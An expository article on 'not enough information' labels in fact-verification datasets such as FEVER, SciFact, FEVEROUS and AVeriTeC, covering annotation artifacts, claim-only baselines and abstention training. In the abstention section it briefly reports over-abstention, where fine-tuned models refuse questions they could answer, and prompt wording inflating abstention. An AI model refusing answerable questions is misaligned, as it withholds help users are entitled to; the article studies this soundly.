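# Annotation artifacts in insufficient-evidence labels and what abstention training learns from them

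## What a "not enough information" label means

Fact verification is a natural language processing task in which a program reads a claim and some evidence and decides how the evidence bears on the claim. Datasets for the task usually have three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. The third label is commonly called "not enough information", or NEI, and it lets a verifier decline to give a verdict instead of guessing. A model may predict NEI because it compared the claim with the evidence and found a gap, or because it learned patterns left by the people and scripts that produced the NEI examples in its training data. An ordinary test score can be the same in both cases.

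*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset that many later ones follow. Annotators wrote 185,445 short claims by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. In a separate step, annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia and labelled it supported, refuted or not enough information (NEI).

### A label for a pair

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) represents a verification example as (c, E, y), where c is the claim, E = {e₁, …, eₖ} is the set of evidence passages and y is the label. The label applies to the pair (c, E), so the same claim can have different labels with different evidence.

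*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) uses the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Three passages together support it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. If any one of them is removed, the correct label becomes NEI, even though the claim hasn't changed.

FEVER's guidelines asked annotators whether the selected sentences alone gave stronger reason to think the claim true or false. The hard cases are those where a sentence seems to rule out the claim but doesn't quite do so. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" next to a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. Annotators were told to mark this claim NEI, since a person can hold two citizenships, though many readers would mark it refuted. They were to mark it refuted only on more explicit evidence, such as a sentence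 saying that Canada had denied her citizenship. By the same reasoning, an article that calls someone an actor does not refute the claim that this person was a lawyer. But a sentence that names a different town does refute a claim about where someone was born, because a person has only one place of birth.

The guidelines also told annotators not to use world knowledge, but it takes world knowledge to know that a person can have two citizenships and only one birthplace. The border between "refuted" and NEI is therefore partly a convention, which a model has to learn along with the reasoning. Prompted language models also need the convention stated explicitly. The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) has a hard rule that a claim the evidence doesn't address is "insufficient" and never "refuted", because without the rule a naive judge confuses facts the evidence omits with facts it contradicts.

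Thorne and colleagues also describe FEVER's NEI label more loosely, as the label for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute. On that reading, E is all of Wikipedia. But a classifier is given only a handful of sentences, and other Wikipedia text may support or refute a claim that five sentences leave open. FEVER's NEI claims therefore come with no evidence, so anyone who trains a classifier on them must supply some.

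### Truth, sufficiency and confidence

Evidence sufficiency is whether the evidence E settles a claim. It is separate from whether the claim is true and from how confident a model is in its verdict. In the Shakira example, a model may be nearly certain from its training that she is not Canadian, and it may be right, but the sentence it was given still does not settle the claim. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting.

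Evidence can be insufficient simply because the source is incomplete or the claim is too new for anyone to have documented the facts. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen et al., 2022) argues that models should give a verdict only when the evidence suffices and should otherwise indicate that it does not. The paper makes detecting missing information a separate task, called Evidence Sufficiency Prediction.

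Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define evidence as more sufficient the more likely a model is to answer correctly with it, rather than judging the evidence alone. They give a fixed model the question and the available evidence, sample several answers, and calculate the share that are correct. The same passages can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another, and a gap in the evidence does not matter if the model can supply the missing fact itself.

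The model's chance of being right is a sensible measure for a system that must decide whether to answer now or search further, because that decision depends on it. It suits fact verification less well, because the datasets define NEI by the evidence rather than by the model's chance of being right. A verdict of "supported" is meant to rest on passages that a reader can check, and a model that fills a gap in the evidence from memory has no passage to cite for it. Its memory may also be out of date.

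### Absent evidence and insufficient evidence

NEI is the correct label when the evidence set is empty, but a program can recognise an empty field without reading the claim. Qiu and colleagues argue that datasets often conflate this case with a much harder one, in which the evidence is related to the claim but isn't enough to decide it. "Hard NEI" refers to examples of this harder kind.

In one of their scientific examples, the claim is that removing H3K9me3, a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA, makes reprogramming more efficient when researchers transfer the nucleus of a human body cell into an egg. The evidence sentence states that faulty reprogramming can cause developmental defects in embryos made this way. It shares the claim's topic and vocabulary but has no bearing on whether removing the mark helps. A program that counts shared words would lean towards "supported", and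 the passage would also pass a check for whether it is on topic.

### Three ways to abstain

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. It separates whether a query can be answered at all from how confident the model is in its response. In practice, abstention takes three forms, and "abstention training" means something different for each.

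A "not enough information" (NEI) label can be a class that a verifier predicts. A verifier with three outputs assigns a probability to each label and abstains when NEI has the highest. It is trained on pairs with all three labels but is given no definition of sufficiency, so it learns whatever separates the NEI pairs from the rest.

**A confidence threshold** lets the model answer only when its confidence exceeds a cut-off. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this old idea to neural networks. The cut-off trades coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, against the error rate on those answers. On ImageNet, the method could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the model's top five. No example needs the label "abstain".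 Training either sets the cut-off using held-out data or makes the model's confidence more accurate. Li and colleagues do the latter by training the probability that a model assigns to answering, rather than seeking more information, towards the measured success rate.

A language model can be fine-tuned to write that it does not know, as in *R-Tuning* (2023). What it learns depends on which training examples contain that reply. A survey by Wen and colleagues describes one method that substitutes "I don't know" for answers the model got wrong or was unsure of, which teaches it something about the limits of its own knowledge. Another method trains the model to output "unanswerable" when it receives an empty or randomly chosen document, so it learns about evidence only in cases where the evidence is absent or off topic. The survey also reports that such fine-tuning can cause over-abstention,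 where models refuse questions they could have answered. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also bases its training reward on whether the model correctly states what information is missing, which is harder to produce from a surface cue than a refusal.

How often a model abstains can depend on the wording of the instruction as well as on whether the model can answer the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated percentage. A prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. Thirteen of twenty paraphrases of the same instruction pushed abstention above 80% at the strictest threshold, though the questions were presumably no harder to answer.

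An NEI output also doesn't always mean that the model abstained. Pavlíček and colleagues traced 34 claims that their fact-checking pipeline marked NEI although the correct label was a definite verdict. The judging model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these, and on the other 18 it gave a verdict that a validation rule then overturned. In one overturned case, the claim was that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions. The model concluded "refuted" in its reasoning but entered "supported" in the verdict field, and a rule changed this to NEI because it found no supporting passage.

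### Artifacts and shortcuts

The suspicion that models might predict labels without the intended reasoning arose earlier in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The label for the last case is "neutral", which is similar to NEI. To create SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

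Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, when it should have done no better than the 34.3% achieved by always choosing the most common label. Neutral hypotheses were recognizable because they were longer and contained more modifiers, superlatives and clauses of purpose. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and its neutral hypothesis adds that she does so to help provide for her family. Workers who have to write something plausible but unconfirmed often add a motive. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their neutral example had puppies running "to catch a stick".

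Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and significantly beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The largest relative gains came on datasets whose hypotheses people had been asked to write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such artifacts in hypotheses written by language models as well.

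An annotation artifact is a pattern, left by the way a dataset was made, that predicts the label without the intended reasoning. A claim-only baseline applies the same test to fact verification. Researchers train and test a classifier on claims with the evidence withheld, as they later did with FEVER. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on an artifact. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where each shape always appeared in the same corners. The network learned to use location instead of shape. It did well on test images with the same arrangement, and the shortcut became visible only when the shapes were moved.

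An artifact in a dataset does not prove that models trained on it use the artifact. Gururangan and colleagues inferred that models rely on artifacts from one strong model's scores, which were 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. But the remaining examples might be harder for other reasons. In a more direct test, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only model had solved and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models with access to both parts mostly followed the edited context. A larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), concluded that whether models do so depends on the task and the dataset.

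Chance accuracy on a partial-input baseline also doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset altered so that the premise contains one code word, the hypothesis contains another, and only the combination reveals the label. A model that sees both can score perfectly without any inference, even though either half alone yields chance accuracy. The same problem could affect NEI labels, because the number of words that the claim and evidence share is also a cue that depends on both.

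### Scoring the NEI label

Take an invented test of 300 examples, 100 for each label.

| Correct label | Predicted supported | Predicted refuted | Predicted NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Refuted | 8 | 82 | 10 |
| NEI | 30 | 10 | 60 |

Recall on NEI is the share of true NEI examples that the model labels NEI, 60 of 100, or 0.60. Precision is the share of its NEI predictions that are correct, 60 of 80, or 0.75. NEI-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. Recall alone is a poor measure because a model that always answered NEI would have perfect recall but a precision of one third, for an NEI-F1 of 0.50. The false-support rate is the share of true NEI examples that the model labels supported, 30 of 100, or 0.30. This is probably the most harmful mistake for a fact-checker, because it endorses a claim that the evidence does not establish.

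Suppose that 60 of the 100 NEI examples had an empty evidence field and 40 were hard NEI, and that the model labeled all 60 empty-field examples NEI but none of the hard ones. The table and the NEI-F1 of 0.67 would not change, but on the hard examples recall would be zero and the false-support rate would be 0.75 (30 of 40).

A model that judges sufficiency would predict NEI for the Acme claim without the passage that places Alder in France, switch to "supported" when the passage is added, and switch back when it is removed. Its prediction would not change if someone reworded the claim or replaced an unhelpful passage with an empty field. A model that detects a cue would predict NEI whenever the cue was present, whatever the evidence established, and would stop when the cue was removed, even if the evidence was still insufficient. Which of these behaviors do models show after abstention training?

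## How datasets obtain their insufficient-evidence examples

Datasets obtain their NEI examples in very different ways, which affects what a model can learn about NEI. This section covers FEVER's procedure in the most detail because later datasets either copied it or tried to fix it.

### How FEVER got its NEI claims

Thorne and colleagues randomly sampled sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. For each sentence, an annotator wrote short claims about the page's subject, each containing a single piece of information. Annotators given only that sentence would mostly have written easy paraphrases, so they also saw the first sentence of every page the sentence linked to. For example, one source sentence lists India's neighbours, and the linked page on China describes it as the world's most populous country. Combining the two gives the claim that India has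 a land border with the world's most populous country.

The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Alteration | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
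| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

NEI claims are a by-product of these alterations, since no annotator was instructed to write one. Some alterations produce them easily. If Wikipedia mentions the UK tour but not the cities, it neither supports nor refutes the London claim, and a tour of the UK doesn't establish whether Obama also went to France. Annotators could also use their own knowledge for the alterations, though not for the original claims, so an altered claim might concern something that Wikipedia doesn't cover at all.

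In the separate labelling step, annotators knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. The screen showed the opening sections of that page and of the pages it linked to, and annotators could add any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. If annotators found sentences that supported or refuted the claim, they marked them as evidence. If they finished looking and had found none, they pressed "Skip" and picked "Not enough information" from a list of reasons, and the dataset recorded no evidence sentences for that claim.

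FEVER defines a claim as NEI (not enough info) if nothing in Wikipedia supports or refutes it, but annotators used the label when a search of a few minutes turned up nothing. The label is wrong by FEVER's definition whenever the evidence was on a page that the annotator didn't open.

The list of reasons had a separate entry for claims that were too vague or personal for any public source to settle. Thorne and colleagues removed the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous. NEI claims make up 35,639 of the remaining 145,449 training claims, or about a quarter, and a third of the development and test sets.

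### Simulated evidence

Thorne and colleagues simulated the missing evidence for the NEI claims automatically, in two ways. The nearest-page method ranked Wikipedia pages by the distinctive words they shared with the claim and took a sentence from the top page. The random method took a sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia. For a claim about Obama, the first method would tend to return a sentence about Obama or someone connected with him, while the second might return one about beetles.

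They trained two kinds of classifier on each version. The decomposable attention model aligns the words of the claim with those of the evidence and compares the aligned parts. The multilayer perceptron, a simpler network, uses word counts and a measure of word overlap. The table gives percentage accuracy on the development set. In the "gold evidence" column, supported and refuted claims came with the sentences that annotators had marked. In the full pipeline, the system had to find its own evidence.

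| Model | Simulated NEI evidence | Gold evidence | Full pipeline, label only | Full pipeline, correct evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | Nearest page | 80.82 | 52.09 | 32.57 |
| Decomposable attention | Random sentence | 88.00 | 50.37 | 23.53 |
| Simpler network | Nearest page | 65.13 | 41.86 | 19.04 |
| Simpler network | Random sentence | 73.81 | 40.63 | 19.42 |

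With gold evidence, training on random sentences gives much higher accuracy, but this may be partly because the test is easier. The NEI claims in the development set have no gold evidence either, so each model was presumably tested on the same kind of simulated evidence it was trained on. If so, the 88.00 partly reflects how easy it is to see that a random sentence about beetles is unrelated to a claim about Obama. In a further test that supports this explanation, Thorne and colleagues replaced the selected sentences with whole pages. The accuracy of the attention model trained on random text fell to 69.05, yet it still recognised nearly all the NEI claims.

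The full pipeline removes this advantage because it retrieves five sentences that share words with the claim for every claim, including the NEI ones. The model trained on random sentences had no training examples that paired on-topic evidence with an NEI label. In an analysis of its errors, Thorne and colleagues found that it recognised fewer NEI claims because it misclassified related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation.

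The two attention models differ by less than two points when only the label is scored and by nine points when the evidence must also be correct, although both received the same retrieved sentences. This is probably because a "supported" or "refuted" verdict earns credit only with correct evidence, while a correct NEI prediction needs none, so the model that recognises more NEI claims loses fewer points under the stricter rule. The two methods perform about equally with the simpler network, so the evidence against using random sentences comes mostly from the attention model.

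Pipeline scores are also a flawed measure of sufficiency. The five retrieved sentences contained complete evidence for only 44.22% of the supported and refuted claims. For the rest, NEI would usually be the right label given the sentences the classifier saw, but the dataset counts it as an error. A model that judged sufficiency perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on more than half of the supported and refuted claims.

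### Judging a text that someone else has chosen

Giving annotators a fixed text and asking about that text alone avoids both the hurried search and the simulated evidence. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fact or Fiction* for SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims about biomedical findings. Their annotators took citation sentences, in which one scientific article reports what another found, and rewrote them as short claims without seeing the cited article's abstract. A different person then read each claim next to that abstract and decided whether the abstract supported the claim, refuted it or did neither.

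Here too, nobody wrote claims specifically for the NEI class. Scientists normally cite an article because they think it supports their claim, but the annotators found evidence in only 63% of the cited abstracts, and 516 claims (37%) have none. The evidence is presumably often in the body of the article, which the annotators didn't consult. The label is still correct for the claim and abstract as a pair, and the abstract is usually on topic, so these are hard NEI examples.

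Preparing the claim-abstract pairs for a model introduces a cue. For supported and refuted claims, Wadden and colleagues trained their classifier on the sentences an annotator had picked as evidence for the verdict. NEI abstracts have no such sentences, so they used a script to pick the ones that shared the most distinctive words with the claim. A classifier might learn to distinguish sentences picked by a person from those picked by word matching. The wording of the claims may be less of a problem for the NEI class. An expert filled the refuted class by writing negated versions of existing claims, avoiding obvious words such as "not", so any differences in style between writers should mark refuted claims more than NEI ones.

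Even when an NEI example pairs a claim with a fixed text, an annotator may not have read that text. In *SciFact-Open* (2022), which extends the task to searching a whole collection of abstracts, every abstract without an evidence label for a claim counts as NEI for that claim by default.

Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) designed *HoVer* around claims that require facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers turned question-answer pairs from an existing dataset into claims and lengthened some by replacing a name with a description from another article. Workers and programs then altered many of the claims by negating them, making them more specific or more general, or swapping a word or a name. Five workers labelled each altered claim against the facts that had supported the original, and Jiang and colleagues kept the claim if at least three workers agreed on the label. The altered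 claims ought to be a good source of hard NEI examples because the evidence concerns the same people and events.

The workers, however, could not reliably tell NEI from refuted. One claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie by an American director, and the evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan directed a film in 2010. "English" seems to contradict "American", but Bale could have made another film that year, so the correct label is NEI. When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority label. Agreement was 90% when refuted and NEI counted as one class, so Jiang and colleagues merged them as "not supported", which covers 43% of the dataset. A model trained on HoVer cannot abstain, because it has a single output for claims the evidence contradicts and claims it leaves unsettled.

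Claim length is also a cue for the merged class. In the training set, 72% of the claims that need two articles are supported, compared with 41% of those that need four, and the four-article claims are much longer (31.6 tokens on average, compared with 19.0). In the development set, the supported shares are 46% and 49%, so a model that had learned to label long claims as not supported would gain almost nothing there.

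To build AmbiFC, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024), in *AMBIFC*, had crowd workers turn yes-or-no questions from a search engine's users into statements, keeping as many of the original words as they could. The researchers split the Wikipedia page that answers each question into passages of at most 20 sentences, and annotators judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. Most of a page is irrelevant to any one question, so collecting neutral examples takes almost no extra work. About 60% of the claim-passage pairs were neutral in an earlier version of the dataset, which Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) presented in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*.

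The same claim appears with several passages and can have a different label with each, as in the contrastive dataset VitaminC, so the claim's wording is a poor guide to the label. The passage's position on the page is a better guide. In the earlier version, only 29% of opening sections were neutral, about half the share for whole pages. The 2024 models receive the section title along with the evidence because Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found in early trials that this improved results. A title can legitimately clarify what a sentence is about, but it can also reveal that the passage comes from far down the page, where neutral labels are common.

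### Keeping the search and recording what it found

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) kept FEVER's open search and extended it to whole articles and their tables. It also required annotators to record the most relevant sentences and table cells they could find as evidence for NEI claims, so this evidence does not need to be simulated.

But the process produced few NEI claims, only 4,242 of 87,026 (5%). One reason may be that writers produced three claims from each source passage, and the first had to be either supported or refuted. Another is a new rule for separating NEI from refuted. Aly and colleagues told annotators to mark a claim refuted if, given the evidence, they would feel misled by it. Under this rule, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer refutes the claim "Shakira is Canadian", while FEVER's guidelines label the same pair NEI. A model trained on both datasets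 therefore gets contradictory labels for when evidence is insufficient.

Aly and colleagues put a disproportionate share of the scarce NEI claims into the test set, where they make up 19% of claims, compared with 3% in the training set. To give the classifier more NEI examples to learn from, they took training claims whose evidence combined sentences and table cells, deleted a sentence or a whole table from the evidence, and changed the label to NEI. Adding these examples raised F1 on the NEI class from 0.09 to 0.34 when the classifier received the annotators' evidence as input.

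The new label is correct only if the deleted part was necessary. In 27% of cases where two annotators worked on the same claim, one annotator's evidence contained all of the other's and more. Some of the recorded evidence is therefore redundant, and deleting a redundant part leaves a claim with sufficient evidence but an NEI label.

In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) used 4,568 real claims that fact-checking organisations had already investigated. An annotator reads the fact-checkers' article, breaks its reasoning into questions, answers them from other web pages that predate the claim where possible, and gives a verdict. A second annotator, who hasn't seen the article, then gives a verdict from the questions and answers alone, which directly tests whether they are sufficient. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat both steps, and if they differ again, Schlichtkrull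 and colleagues discard the claim.

About 8% of the claims, some 380, were labeled "not enough evidence" (NEI). Annotators could stop searching if they hadn't found enough evidence after ten minutes. They could also mark a question as unanswerable instead of deleting it, in which case the evidence contains the phrase "No answer could be found". This phrase records a failed search, but because its wording is fixed, a classifier can detect it without reading the claim. It is the answer to about 4% of the questions, or roughly 475. If those questions are concentrated in the NEI claims, the phrase alone could be nearly enough to predict the label.

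Professional fact-checkers often call a claim false because they can find nothing to support it. Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, annotators generally label such claims "not enough evidence", but they may choose "refuted" when the evidence would almost certainly have turned up if the claim were true. The label therefore depends on what the annotator expected to find. For the claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, an annotator who finds no earlier one chooses "not enough evidence", because an old curfew might have left no trace online. For "Shakira is Canadian", the annotator may choose "refuted", because so much has been written about her that a Canadian connection would have surfaced.

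The cues in the last column of this table are ones that each procedure makes possible. Whether models use them is a separate question.

| Dataset | Who decides | Evidence with an NEI claim | Share of NEI | Cue the procedure invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | One annotator, after a short search | None, so a script must supply it | 25% of training claims | Empty or off-topic evidence; traces of alteration in the claim |
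| SciFact | An annotator who reads one abstract | The cited abstract | 37% | Sentences picked by a script instead of a person |
| HoVer | At least three of five workers | Facts that supported the unaltered claim | Merged with refuted (43% together) | Claim length; traces of alteration |
| FEVEROUS | One annotator, after an open search | The most relevant sentences and cells found | 5% | Gaps where a script deleted evidence |
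| AVeriTeC | Two annotators who must agree | Questions and answers, some unanswered | 8% | The phrase "No answer could be found" |
| AmbiFC | Two annotators, or at least five if either of the first two finds evidence | A passage from the page that answers the question | About 60% in the 2021 version | Position of the passage on the page |

### How reliable the label is

An NEI label based on a search can be wrong if the search missed evidence. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators take 1% of FEVER and search Wikipedia, with no time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of what the experts found. They missed more than a quarter of this evidence, so they may also have labelled some claims NEI that Wikipedia supports or refutes.

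The problem is probably smaller than the figure suggests. Most of the low scores come from claims with a lot of redundant evidence. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits, but an annotator needs only one of them to choose the right label. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples, they found only four wrong labels. A sample of that size should contain about 60 NEI claims, so even if all four errors were among them, the error rate for the class would be around 7%. Of 961 claims on which their search system made an error, 210 had evidence that the system found and annotators had not recorded, but annotators had mislabeled only 13. Missing evidence is therefore common in FEVER and wrong labels seem fairly rare, though checking an NEI label properly would mean repeating the whole search.

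Disagreement between annotators is the more serious difficulty. In FEVEROUS, one of the two annotators chose NEI in a third of the disagreements, although only 5% of the claims have that label. Much of the disagreement comes from the search for evidence. Aly and colleagues measured agreement on verdicts with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.65 overall but 0.92 where both annotators selected identical evidence.

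AmbiFC's annotators disagree even when they judge the same passage. For the 2021 version, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues counted 20,366 disagreements between "supported" and "neutral", 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral", and 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted". Five out of six disagreements were therefore about whether the passage settled the claim at all.

Annotators disagree mainly for reasons other than carelessness. One claim is that you cannot have a skunk as a pet, and the evidence is that keeping one is legal in Britain. Five annotators chose "refuted", one "neutral" and one "supported". At least "refuted" and "neutral" are easy to defend, since the claim doesn't name a country. Another claim is that having six wisdom teeth is rare, and the evidence is that most adults have four but some have fewer or more. Three annotators chose "supported" and two "neutral", presumably depending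 on whether they accepted a likely inference as good enough.

Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues classified 384 examples by the kind of inference they required. Annotators agreed less on examples that involved claims with a missing condition, vague words or inferences about what is probable. A statistical model that included these inference types and other features, such as claim length, accounted for about 37% of the variation in agreement.

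Annotators often knew that a case was open to more than one reading. They could flag a neutral passage as "relevant" or a verdict as "uncertain". Among passages with at least five annotations, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, on a similar scale to kappa) was 0.206 where someone had used a flag and 0.553 where nobody had. The flags matter especially for the neutral label, because a passage that the first two annotators both find neutral gets no further annotations. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimated that more annotations would break this unanimity for 0.9% of such passages across the dataset and 20.9% among the uncertain cases.

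To address this, they train a model to predict how the annotators' votes divide instead of a single label. They score it by 1 − TVD(ŷ, y), where ŷ is the predicted distribution over the three labels, y is the annotators' distribution, and TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For the wisdom-teeth claim, y is 0.6 supported and 0.4 neutral, so a model certain of "supported" scores 0.6. On average, a model trained on the vote shares scored 0.826, and one trained on single labels scored 0.760. The vote shares are arguably the better target for a system that has to decide whether to abstain, because they separate passages that everyone finds insufficient from those that only some people do.

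### False claims that nothing refutes

All these procedures assume that evidence against a false claim can usually be found, which leaves NEI for claims whose truth is open. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that this assumption fails for most real misinformation. One of their examples is a false rumour that COVID-19 vaccine production might kill 500,000 sharks. Before fact-checkers took it up, nobody had reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the rumour by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines contain squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

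To do this, they had to know why people were making the claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych use the term "source guarantee" to mean assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's own grounds. A verifier that receives only the text of the claim has no such assurance. A document about what vaccines contain doesn't mention killing sharks, so the correct label for the pair under FEVER's rule would be NEI.

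They examined how two American organisations, PolitiFact and Snopes, had refuted 100 false or mostly false claims, and set aside 25 that depended on images, scam websites and the like. Of the remaining 75, fact-checkers refuted only 20 (27%) with evidence that contradicts the claim itself. For 49 (65%), fact-checkers needed the source guarantee, either to attack the reasoning behind the claim or to show that it came from satire or another worthless source. They rejected another five because no trusted evidence supported them, and AVeriTeC would usually label such cases "not enough evidence". The sample is small, and some claims fit more than one strategy, but the gap between 27% and what the datasets assume is large.

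Dataset builders have mostly avoided the problem of finding counter-evidence by writing their own false claims. SciFact's refuted claims, for example, are negations of claims that the cited abstract was likely to support, so the counter-evidence exists by construction. This also affects the not-enough-information (NEI) class, which FEVER fills with altered Wikipedia sentences. None of them resembles a false rumour that nobody has yet written about, which is one of the claims a deployed fact-checker is most likely to encounter.

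Collecting evidence for real claims with a search engine introduces a different error, because the results include fact-checks of those claims. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych found such leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, a large dataset built this way. They also read the evidence for 100 claims where their automatic patterns had found no leak. Only 15 had refuting evidence that did not come from a fact-check. They found supporting evidence for 40, and in 35 of those cases it was itself misinformation.

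## Predicting the label from the claim alone

If FEVER's annotators left traces in the wording of claims when they altered them, a claim-only baseline should beat chance. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*.

### FEVER without its evidence

FEVER's development set has 6,666 claims for each label, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%. The table compares that baseline with three claim-only classifiers and two systems that also read evidence.

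| System | Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label every time | Nothing | 33.3 |
| InferSent, random word vectors | Claim | 54.1 |
| InferSent, GloVe word vectors | Claim | 57.3 |
| BERT | Claim | 61.7 |
| Decomposable attention | Claim and evidence | 52.1 |
| NSMN | Claim and evidence | 69.7 |

BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of text that includes Wikipedia, and InferSent is an older sentence encoder. Given no evidence, BERT came within eight points of NSMN, the leading system in a public competition on FEVER.

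That comparison favors BERT because the evidence-reading systems worked with imperfect evidence. The attention model's 52.1% matches the score of FEVER's original pipeline, which often retrieved incomplete evidence, and NSMN presumably relied on retrieved sentences too. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) gives a cleaner comparison using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa scored 61.50% on claims alone and 88.93% with evidence, a gap of 27 points rather than eight.

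Some of those 27 points may have little to do with judging sufficiency. As evidence for the NEI claims, Thorne and Vlachos used random sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to each claim, and RoBERTa may have learned to recognise such sentences. When they left out the NEI claims, RoBERTa scored 79.09% on claims alone and 92.24% with evidence, a gap of 13 points. Evidence helps about twice as much when NEI claims are included, either because the wording of a claim reveals less about NEI than about the other labels, because the substitute evidence is easy to spot, or both.

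A claim-only classifier might also succeed by using facts about the world. To test this, Schuster and colleagues compared the two versions of InferSent, one with random word vectors and one with GloVe vectors, which carry some information about what words refer to because they are trained on a large body of text. The random-vector version was already 21 points above the baseline, and GloVe added only 3.2 points, so they concluded that world knowledge was probably not the main reason for the high scores. The comparison doesn't fully rule out world knowledge, since a classifier can also learn facts from the training claims. BERT's further 4.4 points could come from world knowledge or from better modeling of wording.

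World knowledge should help less with NEI than with the other two labels, because a model may have learned that a claim is true without having learned whether Wikipedia mentions it.

Both papers report only overall accuracy, so they do not show how well a claim-only classifier recognises NEI. RoBERTa's two scores give a rough minimum for its recall on that label. On a balanced test, an accuracy of 61.50% means that recall on the three labels adds up to 184.5 points. If the three-label classifier separates supported from refuted claims no better than the two-label classifier does, those two labels contribute at most 158.2 points (twice 79.09), which leaves at least 26 for NEI. Recall on NEI could therefore be anything from 26%, which is worse than guessing, to 100%. It is probably nearer the lower end, because 55% of the training claims are supported and classifiers tend to predict the most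 common label when the input gives little evidence for any of them.

### Which words go with which label

To find the cues, Schuster and colleagues counted bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words, in the training claims. They ranked each bigram w for each label l by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(l | w) is the share of bigram w's occurrences that fall in claims with label l, and p(l) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is zero if the bigram is uninformative about the label, and it grows as the association gets stronger. The factor p(w, l) is the share of all bigram occurrences that are bigram w in a claim with label l. It keeps rare phrases off the top of the list, since a phrase that occurs only once always predicts some label perfectly in the data.

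The top bigram for refuted claims is "did not", and 83% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, which make up only 20.5% of the training set (29,775 of 145,449). If we use natural logarithms and approximate p(l) by the share of claims that are refuted, the second factor is log(0.83 / 0.205), or 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 1,478 millionths, so p(w, l), the share of all bigrams in the training claims that are a "did not" in a refuted claim, must be about 1,056 millionths.

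The top bigram for NEI is "worked with". NEI claims make up 24.5% of the training set, and 40% of the occurrences of "worked with" are in NEI claims, so the second factor in its LMI is log(0.40 / 0.245), or 0.49. The LMI is 221 millionths, so p(w, l) is about 451 millionths.

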